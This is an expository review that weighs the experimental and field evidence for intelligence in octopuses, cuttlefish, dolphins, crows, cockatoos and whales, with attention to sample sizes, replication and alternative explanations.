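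The studies are also less independent than a reader might assume from their number. The crow experiments on recursion, counted calls, geometry and statistical inference all come from Nieder's laboratory, and two of the New Caledonian crow studies share most of their birds. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, found 47 papers from two decades on how corvids' abilities develop. The data for 21 of them came from Austria, and only seven of the 47 covered more than one species.

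Miller and colleagues report that several corvid species can work out where an object has gone after someone moves it out of sight inside a container. This result has held up better than some others. Different teams found it using the same standard scale, which psychologists first made for human infants, testing 5 to 19 birds per species. Apes and parrots can do this too.

Evidence from food-hiding jays has been less consistent. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) notes that scrub-jays hid food where they expected to find none the next morning, but Canada jays did not, and that some planning results have failed to replicate. In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments designed to distinguish planning from a simpler rule of hiding food wherever it had been scarce. The jays spread their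 food roughly evenly, which fitted neither explanation.

Larger studies are possible. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (2025), the ManyBirds Project pooled tests from dozens of institutions to measure fear of new objects in more than 1,400 birds of 136 species. This fear is far easier to measure than planning, because planning tests can require months of training per bird.

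## Experiments with octopuses, cuttlefish and dolphins

Octopuses, cuttlefish and dolphins are hard to keep and test. Partly for this reason, experiments with them usually involve even fewer animals than experiments with crows and parrots, and other laboratories have repeated fewer of these experiments.

### Why they are harder to test than birds

Most octopuses live for only a year or two and deteriorate quickly at the end, whereas a crow can live in an aviary for years and take part in hundreds of trials. For *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026) obtained ten octopuses, but only three finished the experiment. The others took part in pilot tests or began to deteriorate too soon.

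*Pull or Push* (2016), a study of octopuses and a puzzle box, notes that octopuses often handle apparatus so roughly that it breaks, and that moving an octopus with a net can turn into a tug of war. Octopuses quickly lose interest in objects that yield no food, and the presence of an observer can change what they do. Recent meals can affect results too. In *The effect of unexpected rewards on decision making in cuttlefish* (2022), cuttlefish chose between prey more quickly if they had just eaten a tiny shrimp they were expecting.

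According to the *NSF Workshop Report* (2025), from a meeting on measuring intelligence across species, much of the older research on octopus behaviour was anecdotal and fell short of the standards for vertebrate research. The report also suggests that octopuses may fail some tests because the tasks suit humans better. This is reasonable, but if researchers blamed the test for every failure, no experiment could ever show that octopuses lack an ability. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) warns against projecting human mental categories onto cephalopods, which could also lead people to read too much into a success.

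Dolphins live for decades and learn well from trainers, but few institutions keep them, and many experiments include only two animals. Dolphins also have no hands, so researchers have to redesign tasks that apes and crows solve by manipulating objects.

### Do octopuses learn by watching?

The best-known octopus experiment is Fiorito and Scotto's *Observational learning in Octopus vulgaris* (1992). They trained 27 common octopuses to attack one of two balls, the red one for 18 animals and the white one for nine. The correct ball had a piece of fish behind it, and an octopus that attacked the wrong ball got a 12-volt shock. By the last ten of 40 trials, every octopus was choosing correctly every time. Untrained octopuses in a neighbouring tank then watched the trained ones choose. When the observers were given the two balls, they tended to attack the one they had seen attacked, and they learned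 faster than the trained octopuses had.

This result was surprising for an animal that lives mostly alone, and other researchers soon questioned it. *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses* (Boal, 1996) reports that untrained octopuses came to prefer the red ball without any reward, choosing it 53% of the time on the first day of testing and 78% on the fifth. (Octopuses appear to be colour-blind, so they probably told the balls apart by brightness.) An octopus that chose red after watching a demonstrator choose red may therefore have learned nothing from the demonstrator. The octopuses that watched demonstrators trained to choose white are better evidence, because they had to go against this preference. But critics writing in *Science* suggested that even for these octopuses, seeing another octopus attack a ball may only have drawn their attention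 to it, without teaching them which ball was correct.

The experimenters may also have influenced the octopuses without meaning to. They held the balls on rods by hand, and in nearly all the experiments Boal reviewed, the octopus could see the person. When Boal hid from four octopuses in an earlier experiment, none learned to choose between two kinds of shell. They may have failed for other reasons, though, because they already preferred one shell, Boal used no shocks and the tanks may have been too small. But in later experiments two octopuses did better with a guest experimenter than with Boal, and the animals Boal trained first each day tended to do better than those trained later. Boal suspected that boredom had made her less patient in the later trials.

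Boal concluded that octopuses probably can learn to choose between two objects, but that small details of the procedure affect how well they do. No experiment in the review had ruled out every unintended cue. A second team repeated Fiorito and Scotto's study and reported consistent results, but it published only an abstract, so nobody can check its methods in detail. It is therefore plausible that octopuses can learn by watching, but the evidence is too weak to add much support to the argument from convergence.

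### Mazes, puzzle boxes and slow learning

Much of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, so some researchers doubted that its brain could steer an arm by sight. Octopuses had consistently failed tasks that required combining what they saw with knowledge of where an arm was. *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment using a maze with three compartments, one of which had a visual mark. The octopuses learned to get food by reaching through the maze with a single arm to the marked compartment.

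*Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020) describes simpler mazes that octopuses solved by touch or by sensing how the arm was moving. Once an octopus had learned a maze, it could solve it with arms it had not used there before. As OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own* explains, this is evidence that the learning happened in the brain and not in each arm separately. This evidence addresses a doubt about how unified an octopus's behaviour is, but most vertebrates easily guide a limb by sight.

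Puzzle boxes come closer to testing flexible problem-solving. In *Pull or Push*, seven octopuses learned to get an L-shaped food container through a tight hole in a clear partition, which required both pulling and pushing. The researchers then changed the container's starting position or made the partition opaque. The octopuses did worse after each change but recovered with practice. Octopuses also learn to pull the plug out of a glass jar to reach a live crab, and get faster with repeated trials. Trial and error could explain the improvement in both cases.

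Individual octopuses differ a great deal. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (2025) reports that only three of nine learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube containing a shrimp. All three later played with the floating cap, one of them five times. The other six never had a loose cap to play with, so the study can't show whether better problem-solvers are more playful.

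Octopuses often learn slowly, for example in reversal learning, the test with switching rewards that Moravec cited for birds. *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (2021) found that octopuses could reverse a simple choice of location up to 13 times. Some improved until they made 20 to 30 errors per reversal, and the best single result was seven errors. In other studies, cuttlefish got down to one or two errors, and American cockroaches learned to reverse a choice between smells in a single trial. These results show that octopuses don't stand out on this test, but the tasks were too different (the cuttlefish were escaping from an unpleasant chamber) to conclude that a cockroach is cleverer than an octopus.

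Octopuses had done better in earlier experiments on reversals between visual objects. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* that some of these experiments gave the octopuses practice with the newly correct object after each switch, while others used strong punishment or might have let the experimenter give away the answer.

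Octopuses can also hold a choice in memory for a short time. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes experiments in which a signal indicated whether an octopus should turn left or right at the end of a passage. The octopus usually turned correctly even when the experimenters held it back for up to two minutes. But it tended to move along the wall on the side where it would later turn, so it may have relied partly on its position instead of memory. The review argues that working memory was inherited from a very old common ancestor. If that is right, finding it in an octopus is not evidence that it evolved twice.

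### Octopuses and a crab in a mirror

Kieseler and colleagues recently showed three wild-caught California two-spot octopuses a live crab visible only in a mirror. All three went to the reflection first. After 10 to 12 trials each, they had learned to go straight to the real crab.

In the test, an octopus began in a small chamber at the back of the tank, facing a mirror. The researchers projected a moving image of a crab onto the back wall, to the left or right of the chamber, where the octopus could see it only in the mirror. To earn a live crab, the octopus had to turn away from the mirror and go to the correct side of the back wall. Nobody was in the room during trials, and the researchers released the crabs with fishing line from the next room, which removed the human cues that worried Boal.

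The octopuses chose correctly in 22 of 30 trials. Guessing would do this well between about 0.7% and 4.7% of the time, depending on the statistical test. These figures exclude trials in which an octopus touched the mirror, but including them gives a similar result, 29 correct out of 41. In 59% of the correct trials, the octopus climbed over the side wall of the chamber instead of leaving by the front, so it was moving towards a place it could not yet see.

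Kieseler and colleagues think the octopuses may have related the reflection to an internal map of the tank, but they acknowledge that associative learning could also explain the results. A reflection on the left always meant food on the left of the back wall, so an octopus needed only to learn to go back on the side where the crab appeared. All three chose correctly on their first test trial, before they could have learned this from the test, but three octopuses that were guessing would all choose correctly one time in eight. A better test would move or tilt the mirror, so the octopus had to work out a new relation between the reflection and the prey.

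### Cuttlefish that wait for better food

The strongest recent evidence from cephalopods comes from cuttlefish. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) gave six young cuttlefish a choice between two clear chambers. One opened immediately and held a piece of prawn. The other held a live shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred, but opened only after a delay. If a cuttlefish took the prawn, it could no longer get the shrimp.

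Each cuttlefish's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds. When the shrimp was behind a door that never opened, the cuttlefish took the prawn, so they weren't simply ignoring the prawn when they waited. Some large-brained vertebrates tolerate similar delays, but such comparisons depend heavily on the task, as the varied results for African grey parrots show.

Schnell and colleagues also found that the cuttlefish that waited longest did better at reversal learning. Self-control and learning may go together in cuttlefish, as they seem to in some vertebrates. But with only six cuttlefish in the experiment, one unusual animal could create or hide a correlation. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, so the six may have been unusually cooperative.

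Cuttlefish also use fairly detailed information about their prey. *Cuttlefish use the negation of dead prey to judge food value* (2026) reports that when cuttlefish choose between two small chambers holding different sets of shrimp, they take account of whether the shrimp are dead. This is useful to a hunter, but it might require only a preference for prey that moves.

### What cuttlefish remember

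People remember what happened in a particular event, as well as where and when it happened. Animals can't tell us whether they relive an event, so researchers test for "episodic-like" memory, which combines the same three kinds of information.

Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, adapted a method from research on food-hiding jays. Cuttlefish learned that a less preferred food was available again one hour after they had eaten, and their favourite food only after three hours. Each food had its own place, which changed from day to day in the tests. To do well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten and where, and judge how long ago. Half of the 24 animals were close to the end of their lives, and they did about as well as the young ones.

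This is good evidence that cuttlefish can combine the three kinds of information. How they judge the time is less clear, since they might use hunger or a fading memory to estimate how long ago they last ate.

In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* (2020), cuttlefish learned to choose one panel after seeing an item and another after smelling one. All five animals in the final test chose correctly three hours after encountering an item new to them. They may have remembered the experience itself, but because their training had taught them to expect the test, they could also have chosen a panel straight away and remembered only that choice.

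*False memories in cuttlefish* (2024) tested whether misleading information can distort a cuttlefish's memory, as it can in people. The cuttlefish first learned to choose between patterned tubes that held a shrimp, a crab or nothing. In the tests, they encountered misleading sights or smells between first seeing the tubes and choosing one. Only the misleading sights led to mistakes. These mistakes may have happened because cuttlefish rebuild a memory from separate pieces when they recall it, and sometimes combine pieces from different events. Or the cuttlefish may simply have learned something new about a tube from the misleading sight, and acted on that instead of what they had learned earlier.

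Pendleton and Clayton treat the similar memories of crows and cephalopods as a possible case of convergent evolution. But the evidence for the two groups is not fully independent, because Nicola Clayton of the University of Cambridge helped develop the method with jays and then worked on cuttlefish.

### Why cuttlefish are not evidence about octopuses

An ability found in cuttlefish can't be assumed in octopuses, or the reverse. The octopus line separated from the line of squid and cuttlefish more than twice as long ago as humans separated from dolphins, and nobody would credit dolphins with an ability because humans have it. Popular accounts often overlook this and combine these results into a picture of one clever cephalopod that waits for food, remembers its meals and opens jars.

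Cuttlefish and octopuses also live differently. Cuttlefish spend much of their time camouflaged and still, which Schnell and colleagues suggest may have favoured the ability to wait. Octopuses often search for food by reaching into crevices with their arms. An octopus might be able to wait two minutes for a shrimp, but this would have to be tested.

*The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) estimated that biologists had detailed information on only about 60 of the roughly 800 living cephalopod species. If octopuses and cuttlefish both turn out to have an ability, they may have inherited it from their common ancestor, and it would then count as one origin. If only cuttlefish have it, it would have evolved much more recently, and octopuses would be no evidence for it.

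### Dolphins that follow instructions

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Louis Herman taught artificial languages to two bottlenose dolphins in Honolulu. Akeakamai learned a language of arm and hand gestures, and Phoenix learned one of computer-generated sounds. Each language had a few dozen words for objects, actions and directions, which Herman combined into instructions of up to five words.

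Word order changed the meaning of an instruction. In Akeakamai's language, the signs for "person", "surfboard" and "fetch", in that order, told her to take the surfboard to the person. With the first two signs swapped, she had to take the person to the surfboard. Both dolphins carried out many instructions they had never been given before, so they could not have memorised a response to each one. The trainers who gestured wore opaque goggles so that their gaze could not reveal the right object.

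*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) reports that the dolphins often worked out sentences that had new structures or broke the rules, without explicit teaching. They could also answer whether an object was in the tank by pressing a "yes" or "no" paddle. But they didn't produce sentences, and Herman didn't try to teach them to. The experiments are therefore evidence that dolphins can understand instructions in which order matters, but not that they can describe events, ask questions or build messages of their own.

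The psychologist Ronald Schusterman got similar results with a sea lion named Rocky. He argued that an animal could follow such instructions without anything like human grammar, by learning each sign's category and what each position in the sequence meant. His results also suggest that the ability doesn't require a brain as large as a dolphin's. Herman's work is still strong evidence of flexible learning in two dolphins, but no other laboratory appears to have repeated it with dolphins on the same scale.

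### Imitation

Herman's laboratory also taught dolphins a signal that meant "copy". In one experiment, two dolphins floated side by side, and a partition kept each from seeing the other's trainer. One trainer told the first dolphin to do something, sometimes an action of its own choice. The other trainer then told the second dolphin either to copy the first or to do something else. Marino and colleagues report that the dolphins copied both familiar and new actions. They could also copy people, including people on a television screen, and used their tails to imitate human legs. In another experiment, a dolphin copied electronic sounds, sometimes exactly an octave higher or lower than the original.

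The dolphin's use of its tail to copy a leg is the most informative detail, because the dolphin had to match parts of two very different bodies. Marino and colleagues wrote in 2007 that no mammal except humans had shown such extensive imitation of both sounds and actions. Herman co-wrote that paper, as did Diana Reiss, whose mirror research it also cites, so it is not an independent assessment of their work. Trainers have since taught beluga whales to copy both sounds and body movements.

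### Mirrors

In the standard mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's body in a spot the animal can see only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to find and touch the mark, many psychologists conclude that it recognises itself. Dolphins can't touch most of their bodies, so researchers have to judge whether a dolphin is using the mirror to look at the mark.

*Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin* (Reiss and Marino, 2001) describes tests on two dolphins at the New York Aquarium. Reiss and Marino drew on the dolphins with a black marker, or with a marker full of water to control for the feeling of being touched. The dolphins turned the marked parts of their bodies towards reflective surfaces, and spent longer doing so when the mark was visible. *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* (Morrison and Reiss, 2018) reports that two young dolphins also seemed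 to use a mirror to look at themselves.

Critics objected that the studies lacked suitable controls, and that a dolphin turning in front of a mirror might be greeting what it takes to be another dolphin. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, designed a test that did not require interpreting the dolphins' movements. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins at two German zoos. In some sessions the dye was yellow on one side and transparent on the other, and in others it was transparent on both. The researchers measured how long each eye faced the mirror.

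Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. With transparent dye, they tended to show the mirror their right eye, because the three males usually swam anticlockwise. A yellow mark on the left reversed this preference, but a yellow mark on the right did not increase it significantly. The fourth dolphin ignored the mirror and turned its marked side towards the underside of the water's surface, which also reflects. The two dolphins at one zoo showed no extra interest in yellow marks on each other, so a general interest in yellow marks is unlikely to explain the results.

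This is better evidence than the earlier studies provided, and most of it comes from a different group of researchers. The looks were brief, about 1.5 seconds on average, and Loth and colleagues conclude only that dolphins probably distinguish themselves from others. Some psychologists think passing the test requires even less, only an ability to match the movements in the mirror with one's own.

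A study of belugas, close relatives of dolphins, adds less evidence. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two of them, a mother and her daughter, made movements that the researchers interpreted as looking at themselves. The mother passed one of the initial mark tests in a longer series. One success among many tests could be a coincidence, and the researchers sometimes knew whether the whale had a mark when they coded the recordings. Reiss also co-wrote the study, so it is not fully independent of the earlier dolphin work.

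Even a clear pass on the mirror test would be limited evidence of advanced intelligence. Researchers have reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, passes a version of it. If so, the ability may be far more common than the few famous examples suggest, or the test may be easier than it looks.

### Whistles that work like names

Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle, a pattern of rising and falling pitch that other dolphins can learn. A dolphin on its own makes this whistle more than any other. *Vocal copying of individually distinctive signature whistles in bottlenose dolphins* (King, Sayigh and colleagues, 2013) found that dolphins sometimes copy the signature whistles of others, mostly those of close companions from whom they have been separated.

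A dolphin might copy a whistle without using it to address anyone, so copying alone doesn't make a whistle a name. In a separate experiment, Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played wild dolphins computer-made copies of signature whistles. The dolphins tended to call back when they heard their own whistle but not when they heard another dolphin's, which is much closer to how a person responds to a name.

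Dolphins also turn more towards the whistles of dolphins they know better. *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)* (2016) points out that they might be reacting to how familiar the sound is, without knowing whose whistle it is. King and Janik's result is harder to explain this way because some of the other whistles came from familiar dolphins, although a dolphin's own whistle is presumably the most familiar.

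*What's in a voice* (2017) tested whether dolphins can recognise each other's voices from any whistle, as people can recognise a voice whatever it says. Dolphins heard whistles other than signature whistles from close relatives and from unrelated dolphins they knew. In the 26 trials without possible problems, they turned their heads about 12 times for relatives and 14 times for the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. So dolphins seem to identify each other by the learned pattern of the signature whistle. None of these experiments shows a dolphin using a whistle to tell another dolphin about an absent third.

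### Acting together

In *Bottlenose dolphins can understand their partner's role in a cooperative task* (2018), Jaakkola and colleagues trained pairs of dolphins to swim about 11 metres across a lagoon and press separate underwater buttons within one second of each other. Sometimes the trainers sent one dolphin up to 20 seconds before the other, so the first had to wait for its partner before pressing. The dolphins learned to do this.

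*Evidence that bottlenose dolphins can communicate with vocal signals* (2021) reports that two pairs were more likely to succeed when they whistled before pressing. The whistles may have helped them coordinate. But the researchers did not control when the dolphins whistled, so the whistles might also have been a sign that both were paying attention.

In Japan, Yamamoto, Kashiwagi and colleagues (*Cooperation in bottlenose dolphins*, 2019) gave dolphins a task in which two had to pull on a rope. In successful trials with a delay, the first dolphin usually waited for the second. If the first started pulling alone, the second tended to swim faster. Two teams using different apparatus have now found that dolphins adjust to a partner. A dolphin could do this by learning to act when its partner is in position, without any idea of what the partner knows or intends.

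### How much support each claim has

The table lists the main claims. "Animals" refers to the studies described above, and "support" refers to whether more than one team has found similar results.

| Claim | Animals | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses learn by watching | 27 demonstrators and their observers | A second team, in an abstract only | A preference for red, and human cues |
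| Octopuses find prey with a mirror | 3 | One team | A learned link between reflection and place |
| Cuttlefish wait for better food | 6 | One team | Very few animals |
| Cuttlefish remember what, where and when | 24 | Several studies by overlapping teams | How they judge time |
| Dolphins understand word order | 2 | One laboratory, with similar results in a sea lion | Simpler rules than grammar |
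| Dolphins inspect marks in a mirror | 2 in the first study, 4 in the best-controlled one | Two largely separate teams | What the test measures |
| Dolphins respond to whistles as names | Wild and captive groups | Several studies by overlapping teams | How far the whistles work like words |
| Dolphins time actions with a partner | Several pairs | Two separate teams | A learned rule about the partner's position |

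Dolphins have the best-supported results of the three groups, and octopuses the weakest. This is a problem for the argument from convergence, which has relied mainly on octopuses for its most distant comparison with humans. The somewhat better results for cuttlefish help, because cuttlefish are as distantly related to humans as octopuses are. The case for octopus intelligence rests more on puzzle-solving and flexible behaviour, which researchers have shown reasonably well, than on the kind of planning or reasoning that experimenters have looked for in crows.

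Researchers do not appear to have given octopuses a planning test as strict as the one for New Caledonian crows, or a full version of the cuttlefish tests of waiting and of memory for past meals. No team has given octopuses, cuttlefish, dolphins and crows the same set of tasks, and it would be hard to design one that suited all four.

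## Observations in the wild of tools, songs and traditions

Crows, dolphins and octopuses all have to find food in the wild, whatever laboratory tasks might suit them. Biologists who watch them there can see whether the animals use their abilities for anything that affects survival. A crow that joins sticks together in an aviary, for example, may be doing something wild crows never need to. Biologists can also see whether a habit one animal invents spreads to others.

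Field observation is much less useful for explaining how an animal does something, because observers can't control what it has practised or which cues it sees. They also report some species more than others. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews a collection of more than 2,300 field reports of innovation by birds. After a correction for how much research each group attracts, the genus of crows and ravens is more than eight standard deviations above the bird average for innovation, by far the highest of any genus. Hawks, gulls and herons also innovate unusually often, but parrots are not on Lefebvre's list of such groups. Relative brain size explained only about 13% of the variation between bird families in how varied their new techniques were, so innovation probably also depends on other things, such as boldness and an unpredictable food supply.

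The same collection contains fewer than 100 reports of birds acquiring feeding habits by social learning (learning from other animals or the things they make). Finding out whether a habit has spread this way is harder than noticing the habit.

### Crows that cut tools from leaves

New Caledonian crows tear tools from the barbed edges of pandanus leaves and use them to pull prey out of holes. The torn leaf keeps the tool's exact outline for several years, according to *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow*. Hunt and Gray (2003), in *Diversification and cumulative evolution in New Caledonian crow tool manufacture*, used these outlines to record 5,550 tools from 21 sites. They found three designs: wide tools, narrow tools, and stepped tools that taper from a broad base to a thin tip.

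Crows make all three designs in similar ways and in overlapping areas, and Hunt and Gray found no difference in habitat that would explain which crows make which design. They argued that the designs probably came from one original tool that crows modified over the generations. A stepped tool could be an improved wide tool, since it is sturdy at the base and thin enough at the tip to fit into small holes.

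This history is an inference from where crows make each design today. The outlines don't last long enough to show what crows made before the first stepped tools, and crows might have invented the designs separately. Hunt (2014), in *New Caledonian Crows' (Corvus moneduloides) Pandanus Tool Designs*, described two designs that crows make at the same place with very similar techniques, as one would expect if one design gave rise to the other. Hunt also found signs that the shapes suit different uses. If they do, it is more plausible that a new design was an improvement, but the original argument is weaker, because crows in different places might make different tools just because they hunt different prey.

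For improvements to accumulate, young crows must also copy designs accurately. Crows at some sites have made the same designs for decades, and according to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, young crows that learn to make pandanus tools have at least one parent that uses them. But parents pass on genes as well as habits, and captive crows that watched trained demonstrators showed no sign of imitating them.

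Another possibility is that a crow remembers what a finished tool looks like and works towards it, much as a young songbird memorises a song before it can sing it. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* (Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues, 2018) tested this with eight crows, which first learned that only large or only small pieces of card earned food from a vending machine. They then tore their own pieces from big sheets, with no example in view and rewards given at random. On average, the pieces were about two and a half times larger in area after the crows had learned that large ones worked. This is good evidence that a crow can make something to match a remembered size. The experiment did not test whether crows can learn a whole design from another crow's tool, or remember one for months.

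### Sponges and shells in Shark Bay

In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some bottlenose dolphins tear a sponge from the seabed, wear it over their beak and use it to root for buried fish. The sponge protects the beak from rock and broken shell. *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation in Wild Bottlenose Dolphins* (Patterson and Mann, 2011) suggests that this is worth the effort because many of the fish there lack a swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that returns a strong echo, and so are hard to find by sonar.

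Most of the dolphins that do this are females. Krützen, Mann and colleagues found in *Cultural transmission of tool use in bottlenose dolphins* (2005) that nearly all of the sponge users belonged to one maternal line. Other dolphins fed in the same areas without sponges, so habitat alone could not explain the habit, and the pattern did not fit the simple forms of genetic inheritance they considered. They concluded that daughters learn it from their mothers. This is probably right, but a calf also inherits its mother's genes and follows her to the same feeding grounds for years, so the effects of learning, genes and habitat are hard to separate.

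Another Shark Bay habit provides clearer evidence of social learning. A dolphin sometimes traps a fish in a large empty sea-snail shell, carries it to the surface and shakes the fish into its mouth. *Integrating Genetic, Environmental, and Social Networks to Reveal Transmission Pathways of a Dolphin Foraging Innovation* (Wild, Hoppitt and colleagues, 2020) reports 19 dolphins that did this. The pattern of which dolphins spent time together matched the habit's spread better than kinship or habitat did. Dolphins therefore seem able to learn a feeding technique from companions as well as from their mothers.

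### Octopuses that carry shelters and hunt with fish

For *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus* (2009), Finn, Tregenza and Norman watched more than 20 veined octopuses off Indonesia over about 500 hours of diving. Some octopuses stacked halves of coconut shells under their bodies, walked stiffly along the seabed with them for up to 20 metres, and later hid under them. The shells slow an octopus down and give it little protection while it carries them, so it benefits only when it stops.

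An octopus that carries shells may be planning ahead, or it may have an evolved tendency to carry them whenever it lacks a safe place to hide, as many animals gather nest material without picturing the nest. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could raise young octopuses without shells and see how they behave when they first find one.

Octopuses mostly live alone, but day octopuses in the Red Sea hunt alongside fish of several species. Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 of these groups and reconstructed each animal's movements in three dimensions (*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, 2024). Fish, especially goatfish, did most of the exploring and so influenced where the group went. The octopus had more influence on whether and when the group moved. Octopuses also sometimes punched fish, and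 how often depended on which species were present.

The octopuses evidently respond to what particular fish are doing. This could be useful when they hunt together, because the fish find places worth searching and the octopus flushes prey from crevices the fish can't enter. But the researchers inferred which animals influenced the others from the order in which they moved, and a group can look organised when each member follows a simple rule about where food tends to appear. Groupers also hunt with moray eels, so two species can hunt together without either having a brain like an octopus's. The study is better evidence that octopuses adjust to other animals than that they understand a partner's role.

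### How new habits spread among Sydney's cockatoos

Some sulphur-crested cockatoos, which are large Australian parrots, have learned to lift the lids of household bins in Sydney. Klump, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture*, asked residents where and when they had seen this, and received 1,396 reports from 478 suburbs. Residents had seen cockatoos opening bins in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by late 2019.

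A habit can appear in many places because many birds invent it separately, so Klump and colleagues used network-based diffusion analysis to estimate how much of the spread was social. The method gives each suburb some chance of acquiring the habit independently, plus an extra chance that grows if nearby suburbs already have it. If adding the extra chance makes the model fit the order in which suburbs acquired the habit much better, social learning is the likely explanation. The fit improved overwhelmingly, even after allowing for the number of people reporting and the number of homes in each suburb. The best model attributed 93.9% of the suburbs' cases to social learning (95% interval 86.5% to 97.3%). It also indicated that cockatoos in the north of the city had invented bin-opening a second time.

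Because the analysis treated suburbs rather than individual birds as the learners, a single skilled cockatoo that moved to a new suburb could look like a case of social learning even if no other bird copied it. Klump and colleagues therefore also marked birds and filmed 160 successful openings. Techniques differed more between birds that lived further apart, as expected if cockatoos learn from their neighbours. At one site, nine of 114 identifiable birds could open a bin and another 27 tried and failed, so living among skilled birds was not enough to learn the technique.

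*Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* (Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that followed individual birds. The researchers trained four wild cockatoos to eat almonds in shells dyed red or blue, then offered the almonds at five neighbouring roosts. Within ten days of first seeing the almonds at their roost, 349 birds began eating them. At a roost with no trained birds, none ate an almond for three days. On the fourth day, a young female arrived that had seen others eat almonds 130 times elsewhere. She began to eat, others followed within ten minutes, and 15 more birds joined in before the session ended.

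Penndorf and colleagues also recorded which birds spent time together at three of the roosts. Using a model, they estimated that 99.9% of the learning there came through social contact. Young birds, but not adults, tended to prefer the colour that most others were choosing. The experiment is much stronger evidence of social learning than the map of bins, but eating an almond is simpler to learn than opening a bin. Many birds may only have needed to see that the strange food was safe.

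Klump, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population*, described a second habit, in western Sydney, where cockatoos drink from public fountains by gripping a sprung handle with a foot and lowering their weight to turn it. Cameras at one fountain recorded 525 attempts in 44 days, and 41% of the attempts succeeded. Seventeen of the 24 marked birds tried it, and the team found no sign that the habit was still spreading.

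Klump and colleagues suggest that the fountain habit had already spread by social learning, because so many local birds did it and nobody had reported it elsewhere. This is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for the bins because nobody recorded when each bird started. The lack of reports from other areas may also be because fountains of this design are uncommon there. Each bird also had its own way of turning the handle, so individual trial and error must have played some part.

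### Structure and meaning in whale sounds

Sperm whales exchange codas, short bursts of clicks with a recognisable rhythm. *Individual, unit and vocal clan level identity cues in sperm whale codas* (Gero, Whitehead and Rendell, 2016) describes how large clans differ in their codas, as people differ in dialect, and how whales learn these differences from each other. Codas can therefore indicate a whale's clan, and some also carry information about which whale is calling. Biologists know almost nothing else about what codas convey.

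Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 Caribbean whales. Earlier researchers had sorted these into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues instead described each coda by four features:

- **Rhythm:** the relative spacing of the clicks, with 18 patterns.
- **Tempo:** the overall length of the coda, with 5 typical values.
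- **Rubato:** a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas.
- **Ornamentation:** an extra click at the end.

At least 143 combinations of coda features occurred frequently. Whales seem to notice these features, because when two whales' codas overlapped, the codas matched in length more closely than expected by chance. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) has since reported that clicks also vary in tone quality, in ways that resemble the differences between vowels.

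More combinations allow a coda to carry more information. A choice among 21 equally common types carries log<sub>2</sub> 21, or about 4.4 bits. If rubato can be rising, falling or absent, the four features allow 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540 combinations, or about 9.1 bits. The true figure is lower, because many combinations never occur and whales use some codas far more than others. Gero and colleagues found that two of the 21 types made up 65% of codas, which by itself lowers the older figure from 4.4 bits to at most 3.1. A coda's capacity to carry information also doesn't show that it means anything, and Sharma and colleagues state that they did not study what codas mean.

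A similar gap separates humpback song from language. *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (Arnon, Kirby and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight years of recordings from New Caledonia. The researchers divided the songs into units wherever one sound followed another unexpectedly, a method based on how babies may find words in speech. The units fitted Zipf's law, a pattern found in all known languages, in which the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. According to Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages*, none of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data fitted nearly as well, so the method was not simply creating the pattern.

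Zipf's law describes only how often units occur. If someone shuffled all the words in a novel, the story would be lost, but the words would still follow the law just as well. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, language-like units with a similar distribution emerged even from meaningless sequences as people copied them from one another in a memory game. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* found that common units also tended to be short in a task without any communication, a pattern also reported in both language and whale song.

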